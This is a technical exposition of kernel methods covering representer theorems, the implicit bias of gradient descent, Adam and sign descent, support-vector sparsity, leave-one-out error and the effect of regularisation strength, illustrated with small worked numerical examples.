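A Banach space is a complete space with a norm, which need not come from an inner product. Without an inner product, a measurement L_i of f no longer corresponds to a function in the space, so "weighted sum of the data" needs a new meaning. *When is there a Representer Theorem?* (Schlegel, 2019) uses duality to define it. Let ‖L‖ be the largest value that a linear measurement L takes on functions of norm 1. L is dual to f if ‖L‖ = ‖f‖ and L(f) = ‖L‖·‖f‖. In a Hilbert space, the measurement dual to f is the inner product with f. The general theorem requires a solution with a dual measurement that is a weighted sum of L_1, …, L_n.

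The ℓ1 solution above has this form in the space with the ℓ1 norm. Half the training measurement is L(w) = w_1 + w_2/2. The largest value of L on vectors of ℓ1 norm 1 is 1, reached at (1, 0), so L is dual to the solution.

Schlegel studies reflexive Banach spaces, which include all Hilbert spaces and all finite-dimensional spaces. For any penalty that admits the general theorem, every interpolating solution of the required form also has the smallest norm among all functions that fit the labels. If the unit sphere has no flat pieces, the converse also holds. Penalising ‖f‖, ‖f‖² or e^‖f‖ then gives the same interpolating function, so the solution depends on the space and not on the penalty. If the sphere has flat pieces, different penalties can select different minimum-norm solutions. For example, under the ℓ1 norm with the constraint w_1 + w_2 = 2, every point on the segment between (2, 0)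 and (0, 2) has the minimum norm of 2.

This independence applies to interpolation, but when λ > 0, the penalty also affects how closely f fits the labels. In the example with x = (2, 1), minimizing the squared loss plus ‖w‖² gives w = (2/3, 1/3), and replacing ‖w‖² with another increasing function of ‖w‖ would generally give a different multiple of (2, 1). Infinite-dimensional ℓ1 is not reflexive, and the sparse representer theorems for spaces like it have a different form.

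### Gradient descent moves within the span

The results so far are about minimisers. In practice an algorithm produces the predictor, and it may stop early or settle on one of many minimisers. For gradient descent on the unpenalised training loss, we can check the span directly. By the reproducing property, the gradient of f(x_i) with respect to f is k(·, x_i), so a step of size η is

f_{t+1} = f_t − η Σ_i ℓ'(y_i, f_t(x_i)) k(·, x_i).

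Every gradient descent update is a weighted sum of the functions k(·, x_i). After any number of steps, the difference between the current f and the initial f is therefore in the span of these functions, even if the loss is nonconvex and training has not converged. Stochastic gradient descent has the same property because each step uses a subset of the training points, and so does momentum because it reuses earlier updates.

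The solution still depends on the initial function. In the example with x = (2, 1) and label 2, a step of size 0.1 on the squared loss moves w from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.4). The same step from (0, 1) leads to (0.4, 1.2). Both points fit the label, but (0.4, 1.2) is not a multiple of (2, 1), although the change that produced it, (0.4, 0.2), is. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general result for losses such as the squared loss: if gradient descent reaches zero training loss, it finds the solution nearest to its starting point.

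In the two-point example, with inputs 0 and 1 and labels 2 and 0, the kernel predictor depends on the starting function. Starting from zero, gradient descent with a small enough step size η converges to the exact fit in the span, which predicts −0.5 at the input 2. Starting from k(·, 2), gradient descent keeps the part of that function outside the span and predicts about 0.20 at the same input. Both predictors fit the training labels perfectly. A penalty of λ‖f‖² would remove the difference over time, since each step would multiply the part outside the span by 1 − 2ηλ.

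### Updates that leave the span

Other algorithms transform the gradient before using it. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves every weight by the same amount. From zero, with x = (2, 1), it moves along (1, 1) until it reaches (2/3, 2/3). *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that for a single example, sign descent with suitable step sizes converges to the solution whose largest absolute weight is smallest.

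Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, divides a running average of each gradient entry by the square root of a running average of its square. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, analyse Adam and the related methods AdaGrad and RMSProp on the squared loss. Let the rows of X be the training inputs and y the vector of training targets. If X·sign(Xᵀy) is a multiple of y, all three methods, started from zero, converge to a multiple of sign(Xᵀy). A single training example always meets this condition, so Adam also reaches (2/3, 2/3) here.

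Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry. In the example, that weight is always w_1, so the result is the ℓ1 solution.

| Procedure, starting from zero | Final w | Norm it minimises here | In the span? | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.8, 0.4) | Euclidean | Yes | 0.4 |
| Sign descent or Adam | (2/3, 2/3) | Largest absolute weight | No | 0.67 |
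| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | ℓ1 | No | 0 |

With the squared loss, a training procedure does not always minimize the norm associated with it. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that coordinate descent, for example, can end at a solution whose ℓ1 norm is not the smallest. For mirror descent, which applies the gradient step to a transformed copy of the weights, they find that the transformed weights move within the span of the data, even though the weights themselves may not. If the transformation is the logarithm, for instance, log w moves along (2, 1), and training from (1, 1) ends near (0.61, 0.78).

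Leaving the span can reduce accuracy. Wilson and colleagues construct a classification problem in which one feature equals the label, two features always equal 1, and each example also has features that no other example has. The adaptive methods give all the nonzero weights the same size, so on a new example the two constant features outweigh the informative one and the classifier labels everything positive. Gradient descent makes no errors on the same problem.

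Staying in the span can also make predictions worse. Suppose the possible inputs are d mutually orthogonal vectors with entries ±1, and the label is one of the coordinates. Gradient descent, started from zero and trained on k of these inputs, produces a w orthogonal to all the others. It predicts 0 for each of them, so the average squared error over all d inputs is at least 1 − k/d. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) gives this bound for every algorithm unaffected by rotating the inputs. Methods biased towards sparse weights can do much better on such targets.

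### Logistic loss without a penalty

As noted earlier, the unpenalised logistic loss has no minimiser when the data are separable, meaning that some w classifies every training point correctly. Gradient descent still produces a classifier at each step. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

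where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets and ŵ solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i w·x_i ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the hard-margin support vector machine, whose decision boundary has the largest possible distance, or margin, to the nearest training point. The weight vector w grows without limit while its direction converges to the SVM's.

The reason is the exponential tail of the logistic loss. Once every point is classified correctly, each point's weight in the gradient is roughly exp(−y_i w·x_i). As w grows, the points nearest the boundary dominate the gradient, so they alone determine the limiting direction. Unlike with the squared loss, the starting point does not affect that direction, because any fixed vector becomes negligible beside the growing term ŵ log t. The result also holds for kernels, because gradient descent from zero stays in the span of the data, which has at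 most n dimensions, and we can treat the predictor as a weight vector in that space.

The direction converges very slowly. For almost all data sets, its error after t steps shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million reduces the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the error in the direction. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why further training can improve a classifier whose training loss is already tiny. Their theorem requires a small enough step size and a predictor without an offset. Adding an offset b as a constant feature leads to a slightly different SVM that also penalises b².

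Gunasekar and colleagues extend the result to steepest descent, which chooses each step using a given norm. With the exponential loss and small enough steps, steepest descent maximises the margin measured in that norm. Coordinate descent is steepest descent in the ℓ1 norm, so it maximises the ℓ1 margin, and its limiting direction can lie outside the span of the data.

Adam's limiting direction has proved harder to characterise because it depends on the batch size and on ε, a small constant that software adds to Adam's denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Adam maximises the max-norm margin, as sign descent does, when ε = 0 and every step uses the full training set. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) establishes rates for both methods with more than two classes. Gronich and Vardi (2026) extend the margin results to some nonlinear networks in *The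 Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam with one example per step converges to the ordinary SVM direction instead.

With any fixed ε > 0, the gradients eventually become so small compared with ε that Adam's updates are nearly proportional to the gradient. The classifier's direction then tends to that of the SVM, which is in the span. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate how long this takes for full-batch training. If the step size falls like 1/√t, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε)², which is about 340 times a constant for the common default ε = 10⁻⁸. At that point the classifier still nearly maximises the max-norm margin. Reaching a larger Euclidean margin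 than that of any max-norm solution takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε, or exponentially in a power of 1/ε if the step size falls like 1/t. A training run of ordinary length may therefore end well before Adam approaches the SVM. The late change of direction can make predictions on new inputs better or worse, depending on the data.

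## Support vectors and the influence of single training examples

When gradient descent minimises the logistic loss on separable data, the training points nearest the boundary determine the limiting classifier. An SVM also depends only on some of the training points, its support vectors, whose coefficients are nonzero. Many of the other coefficients are zero because of the hinge loss, as a derivation of the coefficients shows. The representer theorem does not explain these zeros, since it allows all n coefficients to be nonzero.

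### The margin

*A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) begins with data that some function f classifies without error. In feature space, the decision boundary f = 0 is flat, and the distance from a training point to it is |f(x_i)|/‖f‖. The margin is the smallest of these distances. Multiplying f by a positive constant does not move the boundary, so we can scale f to make the smallest value of y_i f(x_i) equal to 1. The margin is then 1/‖f‖, and maximising it means minimising ‖f‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i, which is the hard-margin SVM problem.

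Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 in the two-point example have the labels +1 and −1. The solution is the function from the earlier calculation, with coefficients (2, −2) and norm 2. The margin is therefore ½, which is half the kernel distance between the inputs.

If no function in the space separates the classes, the hard-margin problem has no solution. Cortes and Vapnik point out in *Support-Vector Networks* (1995) that minimising the number of training errors is NP-complete in general, and so probably intractable. Their soft-margin SVM minimises the total shortfall from the margin instead.

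### The dual problem and its three cases

Let ξ_i ≥ 0 be the amount by which y_i f(x_i) may fall short of 1. The soft-margin problem is

minimise ½‖f‖² + C Σ_i ξ_i subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0.

At the solution, each ξ_i is as small as the constraints allow, so it equals the hinge loss, and the optimisation problem with C = 1/(2λ) is the usual regularised one. Cortes and Vapnik mostly work with the square of the total shortfall and treat the plain sum, now the standard choice, in an appendix.

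To find the coefficients, we introduce a multiplier a_i ≥ 0 for each margin constraint and r_i ≥ 0 for each constraint ξ_i ≥ 0. The Lagrangian is

L = ½‖f‖² + C Σ_i ξ_i − Σ_i a_i (y_i f(x_i) − 1 + ξ_i) − Σ_i r_i ξ_i.

Setting its derivatives with respect to f and ξ_i to zero gives

f = Σ_i a_i y_i k(·, x_i) and a_i + r_i = C.

The first equation is a kernel expansion with coefficients α_i = a_i y_i. The second restricts a_i to the range from 0 to C, because r_i cannot be negative. Substituting both into L leaves the dual problem:

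maximise Σ_i a_i − ½ Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j y_i y_j k(x_i, x_j) subject to 0 ≤ a_i ≤ C.

An unpenalised offset b adds the constraint Σ_i a_i y_i = 0. The hard-margin SVM has the same dual without the upper limit C.

At the solution, a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. If a_i > 0, then y_i f(x_i) = 1 − ξ_i. If a_i < C, then r_i > 0 and ξ_i = 0. This leaves three cases:

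| Size of the coefficient, a_i | Value of y_i f(x_i) | Position of the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 1 | On the margin or beyond it |
| Between 0 and C | Exactly 1 | On the margin |
| C | At most 1 | On the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary |

A small data set shows all three. The kernel is linear, xx', so f(x) = wx. The inputs are ½, −1 and 2, the labels are +1, −1 and +1, and λ = 0.5, so C = 1. The solution is w = 1. The values of y_i f(x_i) are ½, 1 and 2, and the coefficients are 1, −½ and 0. The sum of the inputs weighted by these coefficients equals w, since 1 × ½ + (−½) × (−1) + 0 × 2 = 1.

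### Why some coefficients are zero

For convex losses, De Vito and colleagues' formula gives each coefficient as −ℓ'(y_i, f(x_i))/(2λ), so a coefficient can be zero only where the loss has zero slope. The hinge loss has zero slope wherever y_i f(x_i) exceeds 1, the squared loss only at an exact fit, and the logistic loss nowhere. The representer theorem applies to all three losses, but only the hinge loss gives zero coefficients over a whole range of predictions.

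Kowalczyk, in *Sparsity of data representation of optimal kernel machine and leave-one-out estimator*, proves a general version for differentiable convex losses. If there is any chance of fewer than n support vectors, then for some label the loss must be zero at two different predictions. The result assumes that the data have a continuous density, that n is no larger than the dimension of the RKHS, and that the kernel is analytic (equal to its Taylor series near each point), as the Gaussian kernel is.

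In regression, the loss max(0, |y − f(x)| − ε) is flat, at zero, for errors smaller than a tolerance ε. In *Sparsity of SVMs that use the ε-insensitive loss*, Steinwart and Christmann study the case where every label is a true value plus noise from one symmetric, single-peaked distribution. For a rich enough RKHS and a suitably decreasing regularisation strength, the fraction of support vectors approaches the probability that the noise exceeds ε in absolute value. With standard normal noise, this probability is 32% for ε = 1 and 4.6% for ε = 2.

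A wider tolerance ε can make the predictor less accurate. Steinwart and Christmann bound the error in estimating the conditional median by a multiple of the square root of the excess loss. The multiplier is √(2/q(ε)), where q is the noise density. For standard normal noise, it rises from about 2.9 at ε = 1 to 6.1 at ε = 2.

### How many support vectors to expect

In classification, the number of support vectors depends largely on label noise. Let η(x) be the probability that an example with input x has the label +1. The best possible classifier picks the more likely label and is wrong with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The Bayes risk is the average of this error probability over the inputs.

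Steinwart (2003), in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, proved lower bounds on the number of support vectors. In a second paper with the same main title, Steinwart found the exact limits of the fraction of support vectors as n grows. For the Gaussian kernel with a fixed width, they are:

- twice the Bayes risk for the hinge loss;
- the probability that η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1, so that both labels are possible, for the squared hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x))²;
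- 1 for the squared loss.

These limits require that the inputs lie in a closed ball and have a density, and that each class is the more likely one for a positive share of the inputs. With an offset, the hinge result also needs some inputs where η(x) is not 0, ½ or 1, and the squared hinge result needs a positive Bayes risk. Steinwart averages the losses and lets the regularisation strength tend to zero slowly enough. When we sum the losses instead, λ/n must tend to zero slowly, so λ itself can grow. The lower bound for the hinge loss holds if λ grows faster than √(n log n) but more slowly than n.

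Duality explains the hinge result. The soft-margin problem and its dual have the same optimal value, so

½‖f‖² + C Σ_i ξ_i = Σ_i a_i − ½‖f‖², and therefore Σ_i a_i = ‖f‖² + C Σ_i ξ_i.

No a_i exceeds C, so the number of support vectors is at least Σ_i a_i / C, which is at least Σ_i ξ_i, the total hinge loss on the training set. In large samples, the average hinge loss approaches the lowest expected value that any function can reach. At each input, predicting the more likely label, +1 or −1, minimizes the expected hinge loss. The loss is then 0 if that label occurs and 2 if the other does, so the lowest expected loss is twice the Bayes risk.

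Steinwart proves the matching upper bound using the fact that the Gaussian kernel is analytic. As a result, the fraction of training points exactly on the margin approaches zero, so almost every a_i is either 0 or C. The penalty term also becomes negligible, and the fraction of training points that are support vectors approaches the average hinge loss.

Consider two distributions with a Bayes risk of 10%. In one, the less likely label has probability 10% at every input. In the other, it has probability 25% in a region containing 40% of the inputs, and the labels are certain elsewhere. For a large training set, the limits are:

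| Where the noise is | Hinge | Squared hinge | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% at every input | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% in a region with 40% of the inputs | 20% | 40% | 100% |

In the first distribution, the 10% of examples with the less likely label are on the wrong side of the boundary, and their coefficients all have size C. Coefficients of the opposite sign must nearly balance them, or the norm of f would be too large. These balancing coefficients come from another 10% of the examples, which have the more likely label but fall just inside the margin.

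An SVM trained on a million noisy examples of this kind would have about 200,000 support vectors, and each prediction would need that many kernel evaluations. Without label noise, and if the predictor has no offset, the fraction of support vectors tends to zero for both hinge losses. With the squared loss, the predictor still uses almost every example. For kernels with a less flexible RKHS, such as polynomial kernels, the fraction for the hinge loss tends to the lowest expected hinge loss within that space, which is generally more than twice the Bayes risk.

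### Estimating class probabilities

The squared hinge loss produces more support vectors than the hinge loss, but its predictions contain more information about η(x), the probability that x has label +1. In large samples, its predictor approaches 2η(x) − 1, from which we can recover η(x). The hinge predictor approaches 1 whether η(x) is 0.6 or 0.99.

*Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2007) shows that this trade-off is unavoidable for a broad class of convex losses. If the prediction identifies some probability η_0 below ½, meaning that no other value of η gives the same prediction, then there is no sparsity at any input with η(x) between η_0 and 1 − η_0. Giving up the ability to estimate probabilities in part of this range does not restore sparsity.

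The loss u²/3 + 2u/3, where u = max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), is a compromise between the hinge loss and the squared hinge loss. Its best prediction is 4η − 2 when η is between ¼ and ¾, −1 when η is lower, and 1 when η is higher. Bartlett and Tewari prove that nearly every example with η(x) between ¼ and ¾ becomes a support vector. The fraction of examples that become support vectors is 4η where η is below ¼, and 4(1 − η) where it is above ¾. Their conditions on the kernel and the data are similar to Steinwart's. With 10% noise at every input, this loss makes 40% of the examples support vectors, compared with 20% for the hinge loss and 100% for the squared hinge.

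### Coefficients and the effect of deleting an example

We can measure an example's influence by deleting it, retraining and seeing what changes. For kernel ridge regression, we can calculate the result without retraining. Let f^(−i) be the predictor trained without example i, and let r_i = y_i − f^(−i)(x_i) be its error on that example, called the leave-one-out residual.

Imagine putting example i back with the label f^(−i)(x_i) instead of y_i. The predictor f^(−i) fits this label exactly and already minimises the rest of the objective, so it is also the solution for the altered training set. Its coefficient on example i is zero, because each coefficient is the training error divided by λ. The new label is r_i less than the old one, so if G = (K + λI)⁻¹, the i-th coefficient has changed from α_i to α_i − r_i G_ii. Setting this to zero gives

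r_i = α_i / G_ii.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give this formula. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) proves an equivalent one, (y_i − f(x_i))/(1 − A_ii) with A = K(K + λI)⁻¹. The two agree because y_i − f(x_i) = λα_i and 1 − A_ii = λG_ii.

In the original two-point example, with labels 2 and 0 and λ = 0.5, both diagonal entries of G are 0.75. Dividing the coefficients 1.5 and −0.5 by 0.75 gives leave-one-out residuals of 2 and about −0.667. We can check the first directly. Without the example at input 0, the only remaining label is 0, so the predictor is zero everywhere and misses the label 2 by 2.

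The ratio of coefficient to residual depends on an example's neighbours. With the same kernel and λ, consider two examples at the same input and a third very far away. The diagonal entry of G is 1.2 for each example in the pair and about 0.67 for the distant one, so a coefficient of 1 corresponds to a residual of 0.83 for an example in the pair and 1.5 for the distant one. When an example with a close neighbour is deleted, the neighbour still supplies much of the same information.

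Deleting an example and retraining also differs from dropping its term α_i k(x, x_i) from the kernel expansion. Representer-point methods report terms of this kind for deep networks. In the two-point example, the prediction at input 1 is 0.25. Dropping the first term, which contributes 0.75 there, would change the prediction to −0.5. Retraining without the first example changes it to 0, because the second coefficient rises from −0.5 to 0. In general, deleting example i and retraining lowers the prediction at x by r_i Σ_j G_ji k(x, x_j), which depends on the whole training set.

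For SVMs, the coefficients can be even less informative about deletion. In the three-point example with the linear kernel, the largest coefficient belongs to the input ½. Deleting this example leaves w unchanged at 1, because the coefficient at −1 changes from −½ to −1 to compensate. Deleting the example at −1, whose coefficient is half as large, reduces w to ½. Kowalczyk proves that deleting a support vector changes the predictor with probability 1 under the conditions described earlier. The three-point example does not meet those conditions, because its RKHS has only one dimension and the hinge loss is not differentiable.

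Large coefficients can still help find unusual examples. Boser and colleagues ranked the support vectors of a hard-margin digit classifier by coefficient, and some of the highest-ranked images were meaningless or ambiguous. Removing such images reduced the test error. The ranking is less useful with a soft margin, because all examples that violate the margin have coefficients of the same size, C, so it can't distinguish a badly mislabelled example from one just inside the margin.

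### A bound on the error from the number of support vectors

If an SVM's coefficient on an example is zero, deleting that example does not change the predictor, since the other coefficients still satisfy all the optimality conditions. The example has y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1, so the predictor trained without it classifies it correctly. Leave-one-out mistakes can therefore occur only at support vectors, and

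leave-one-out error rate ≤ (number of support vectors)/n.

The leave-one-out error rate, averaged over random training sets of size n, equals the expected error on new data after training on n − 1 examples. The expected fraction of support vectors is therefore an upper bound on that error. Boser and colleagues tighten the bound for the hard margin by counting only linearly independent support vectors.

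The number of features does not appear in the bound. Cortes and Vapnik trained polynomial classifiers, a separate one for each digit, on 7,300 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. Raising the degree from 3 to 7 made the feature space about ten billion times larger, but the average number of support vectors rose only from 148 to 190. For each classifier, the bound was at most 3% and the test error was at most 1.5%. On a second set of 60,000 images, the classifier for the digit 9 had 2,765 support vectors, which gives a bound of 4.6%. It misclassified 63 of 10,000 test images, or 0.63%.

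The bound is loose because the SVM often classifies a support vector correctly even after training without it. In the three-point example, two of the three points are support vectors, but the SVM makes no leave-one-out mistakes. If the Bayes risk is 10% and the conditions of Steinwart's theorem hold, the bound tends to 20% while the error tends to 10%.

Kowalczyk shows that the inequality becomes an equality if we count margin errors, meaning predictions with a positive loss, instead of misclassifications. The number of leave-one-out margin errors then equals the number of support vectors. The proof assumes a differentiable loss, but Kowalczyk notes that the results extend to the hinge loss with minor modifications. In the three-point example, the leave-one-out values of y_i f(x_i) are ½, ½ and 2, so there are two margin errors and two support vectors.

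### When every training point is a support vector

Steinwart's limits apply when the kernel is fixed while the training set grows. If the number of features grows faster than the number of examples, every training point can be a support vector of a hard-margin SVM, even when the labels contain no noise. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) proved this for linear classifiers with Gaussian features in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*. The SVM then equals the minimum-norm interpolation of the labels, which gradient descent from zero on the squared loss also produces.

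Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, show that when the Gram matrix K is invertible, every training point is a support vector exactly when each entry of K⁻¹y has the same sign as its label. This is because K⁻¹y gives the coefficients needed to interpolate the labels, which would also solve the SVM's dual problem without the constraints a_i ≥ 0. When there are many independent features of similar size, different training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so K is close to a multiple of the identity and K⁻¹y is close to a multiple of y.

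The leave-one-out formula gives another form of the condition. With λ = 0, each coefficient is r_i times a positive number, so it has the same sign as y_i exactly when y_i f^(−i)(x_i) < 1. Every point is therefore a support vector if and only if interpolating the other n − 1 labels never reaches or overshoots the held-out label.

*Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) gives a threshold for when every training example becomes a support vector. With n examples, fixed labels and independent standard Gaussian features, the threshold is about 2n log n features, or about 13,800 for 1,000 examples. As n grows, the probability that every example is a support vector tends to 0 below the threshold and to 1 above it. In simulations with six different feature distributions and 400 trials per setting, the change occurred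 at almost the same number of features.

If some features vary much more than others, the raw number of features can be a misleading guide to how many training points become support vectors. Hsu and colleagues compare two SVMs trained on the same 32 points with more than 32,000 sine and cosine features. All 32 points were support vectors when the weights on the features were fairly even, but only 18 were when a few features had most of the weight. Their theorem therefore uses effective dimensions, one of which is the sum of the feature variances divided by the largest variance.

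When all points are support vectors, the leave-one-out bound is 100%, so it gives no information about the error. The usual margin-based bounds do not help either, since Hsu and colleagues show that they stay above a fixed constant in this regime. The classifier may still be accurate. Muthukumar and colleagues identify feature distributions for which its classification error tends to zero, although the same function does no better in squared error than predicting zero everywhere.

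## What the regularisation strength controls

The regularisation strength λ affects the size of the coefficients, how closely the predictor fits the training labels, and how accurate it is on new inputs. The representer theorem cannot help us choose λ, because it gives the solution the same form for every positive λ.

### Shrinkage along the eigenvectors

Kernel ridge regression shows the effect of λ most clearly. The coefficients are (K + λI)⁻¹y, so the fitted values are K(K + λI)⁻¹y. Let u be an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ. The matrix K multiplies u by μ, and (K + λI)⁻¹ multiplies it by 1/(μ + λ). The fit therefore keeps a fraction

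μ/(μ + λ)

of the part of y that lies along u. This fraction is close to 1 if μ is much larger than λ, ½ if the two are equal, and close to 0 if μ is much smaller. Fitting a unit of u exactly takes a squared norm of 1/μ, so the directions that shrink most are those with the largest penalty. For smooth kernels, these are usually patterns of labels that change rapidly between neighbouring inputs.

In the two-point example, the labels (2, 0) are the sum of the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. Three values of λ give:

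| λ | Fraction kept of (1, 1) | Fraction kept of (1, −1) | Fitted values | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | (1.25, 0.25) | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.05 | (0.18, 0.08) | 0.03 |

As λ grows, the two fitted values become small, and the second is positive even though its label is 0. When λ is very large, (K + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, so the predictor is close to Σ_i y_i k(x, x_i)/λ. Each label is then weighted in proportion to its example's similarity to x, with no correction for similarity between the training examples.

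The effective degrees of freedom is the sum of μ/(μ + λ) over all n eigenvectors. It is 2 in the first row of the table, 1.25 in the second and 0.18 in the third. For linear regression with p linearly independent features and at least p examples, it approaches p, the number of fitted weights, as λ goes to zero. It also equals the trace of A = K(K + λI)⁻¹, whose diagonal entry A_ii is how much the i-th fitted value rises when its own label rises by 1. A predictor with many effective degrees of freedom fits its training labels closely, including their noise.

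### Balancing bias and variance

Suppose each label is a true value plus independent noise with variance σ². Along a unit eigenvector where the true values have component θ, the expected squared error of the fit is

(λ/(μ + λ))²θ² + (μ/(μ + λ))²σ².

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from shrinking the true values, and the second is the variance, which comes from the noise that remains. Raising λ increases the bias and reduces the variance. Their sum is smallest at λ = σ²μ/θ², which generally differs between eigenvectors, so a single λ generally can't minimise the sum for all of them.

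If the true values in the two-point example are 2 and 0 and the noise variance is 1, the best λ is 0.75 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.25 along (1, −1). The best single λ for both directions is about 0.37, which gives a total expected squared error of 1.41, compared with 2 for fitting the data exactly and 4 for predicting zero.

In the Bayesian setting described earlier, the true function is a draw from a Gaussian process with covariance k. There θ² has expected value μ in each direction, so the best λ is σ² for all of them.

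### The regularisation path of an SVM

The SVM has no simple shrinkage formula, but its coefficients are piecewise linear in C = 1/(2λ). The size of the i-th coefficient, a_i, is C for examples inside the margin and 0 for those beyond it. For examples exactly on the margin, the coefficients solve the linear equations y_i f(x_i) = 1. Each coefficient therefore changes linearly with C until an example moves to a different group, which starts a new linear segment.

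In *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine* (2004), Hastie, Rosset and colleagues use this structure to compute the solution for every C with essentially the same amount of computation as fitting one SVM. They argue that the choice of C can be critical, in response to the common practice of leaving it at a default value, which often gives the least restrictive model.

For the two-point Gram matrix with labels +1 and −1 and no offset, a_1 and a_2 equal a common value a by symmetry. The SVM dual objective is then 2a − a²/2, which increases until a = 2. The coefficients are therefore (C, −C) up to C = 2 and (2, −2) for larger C. In terms of λ, the solution stops changing once λ falls to 0.25. Kernel ridge regression on the same labels has coefficients ±1/(0.5 + λ), which reach ±2 only in the limit as λ goes to 0. Both methods put the decision boundary at the input ½ for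 every λ, so here the regularisation strength changes the size of the predictions but not the classifications.

The earlier three-point example has more breakpoints. Its inputs are ½, −1 and 2, its labels are +1, −1 and +1, and its predictor is f(x) = wx.

| Range of C | w | a at ½ | a at −1 | a at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/7 | 3.5C | C | C | C |
| 1/7 to 1/3 | 0.5 | C | C | (1 − 3C)/4 |
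| 1/3 to 2/3 | 1.5C | C | C | 0 |
| 2/3 to 2 | 1 | C | 1 − C/2 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | C/2 | C | 0 | 0 |
| Above 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The number of support vectors falls from three to one as C increases. For small enough C, every example is inside the margin, so an SVM without an offset compares the total kernel similarity of x to the positive examples with its total similarity to the negative ones. If the data are separable and C is at least as large as every hard-margin coefficient, the solution is the hard-margin SVM.

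### Stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, prove a guarantee that depends directly on λ. It applies to convex losses whose slope never exceeds some constant L in size (1 for the hinge loss) and kernels with k(x, x) ≤ κ² for every x. If we delete any one training example and retrain, the loss at any point, whether or not it is in the training set, changes by at most

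L²κ²/(2λ).

This property is called uniform stability. The proof uses the curvature of the penalty. Let f minimise the full objective and g the objective without example i. Because the penalty is λ‖f‖² and the loss is convex, the full objective is higher at g than at f by at least λ‖f − g‖², and the reduced objective is higher at f than at g by at least the same amount. Adding the two inequalities cancels everything except the loss on example i:

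2λ‖f − g‖² ≤ ℓ(y_i, g(x_i)) − ℓ(y_i, f(x_i)).

The right-hand side is at most L|g(x_i) − f(x_i)|, which is at most Lκ‖f − g‖ by the reproducing property. So ‖f − g‖ ≤ Lκ/(2λ). No prediction changes by more than Lκ²/(2λ), and no loss changes by more than L²κ²/(2λ).

For the hinge loss and a kernel with κ = 1, deleting one training example changes predictions by at most 1/(2λ) = C. The two-point SVM reaches this limit when C is at most 1. Deleting the example at input 0 removes the term C·k(·, 0) and leaves the other coefficient at −C, so the prediction at input 0 changes by exactly C. For larger C, the bound can be very loose. At C = 100, it allows a change of 100, but the prediction at input 0 changes by only 1.5.

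Stability limits how far the training error can differ from the error on new data, because both quantities change little when one example does. For an SVM without an offset, Bousquet and Elisseeff show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate ≤ average clipped hinge loss + κ²/λ + (1 + 2nκ²/λ)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where clipping means counting any training loss above 1 as 1. With 10,000 examples, κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the terms after the training loss add up to 0.04 for λ = 10,000, 0.26 for λ = 1,000 and 2.5 for λ = 100. The last value says nothing, since an error rate cannot exceed 1.

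The largest λ does not give a useful guarantee either. At λ = 10,000, each coefficient is at most 1/20,000 in size, so no prediction can exceed ½. Every training loss is then at least ½, and so is the bound on the error rate. Stability alone does not make a predictor accurate, since one that does not depend on its training data is perfectly stable.

### Learning rates

How λ should change with the amount of data depends on the kernel and the target function. We write τ = λ/n for the regularisation strength when the losses are averaged. As n grows, the eigenvalues of K/n approach the eigenvalues t_1 ≥ t_2 ≥ … of an integral operator, which depend on the kernel and the distribution of inputs. We assume that t_j falls like j^(−b) for some b > 1, and that the target's component along the j-th eigenfunction is a_j·t_j^(c/2), where the sum of the a_j² is finite. The target belongs to the RKHS if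 c = 1, and a larger c means that it is smoother relative to the kernel.

The squared bias is then roughly the sum of the terms a_j²·t_j^c·(τ/(t_j + τ))², each of which is at most a_j²·τ^c if c is no more than 2. The variance is roughly σ²/n times the number of eigenvalues above τ, which grows like τ^(−1/b). The squared bias and the variance are of the same order when

τ ≈ n^(−b/(bc+1)), which gives an error of about n^(−bc/(bc+1)).

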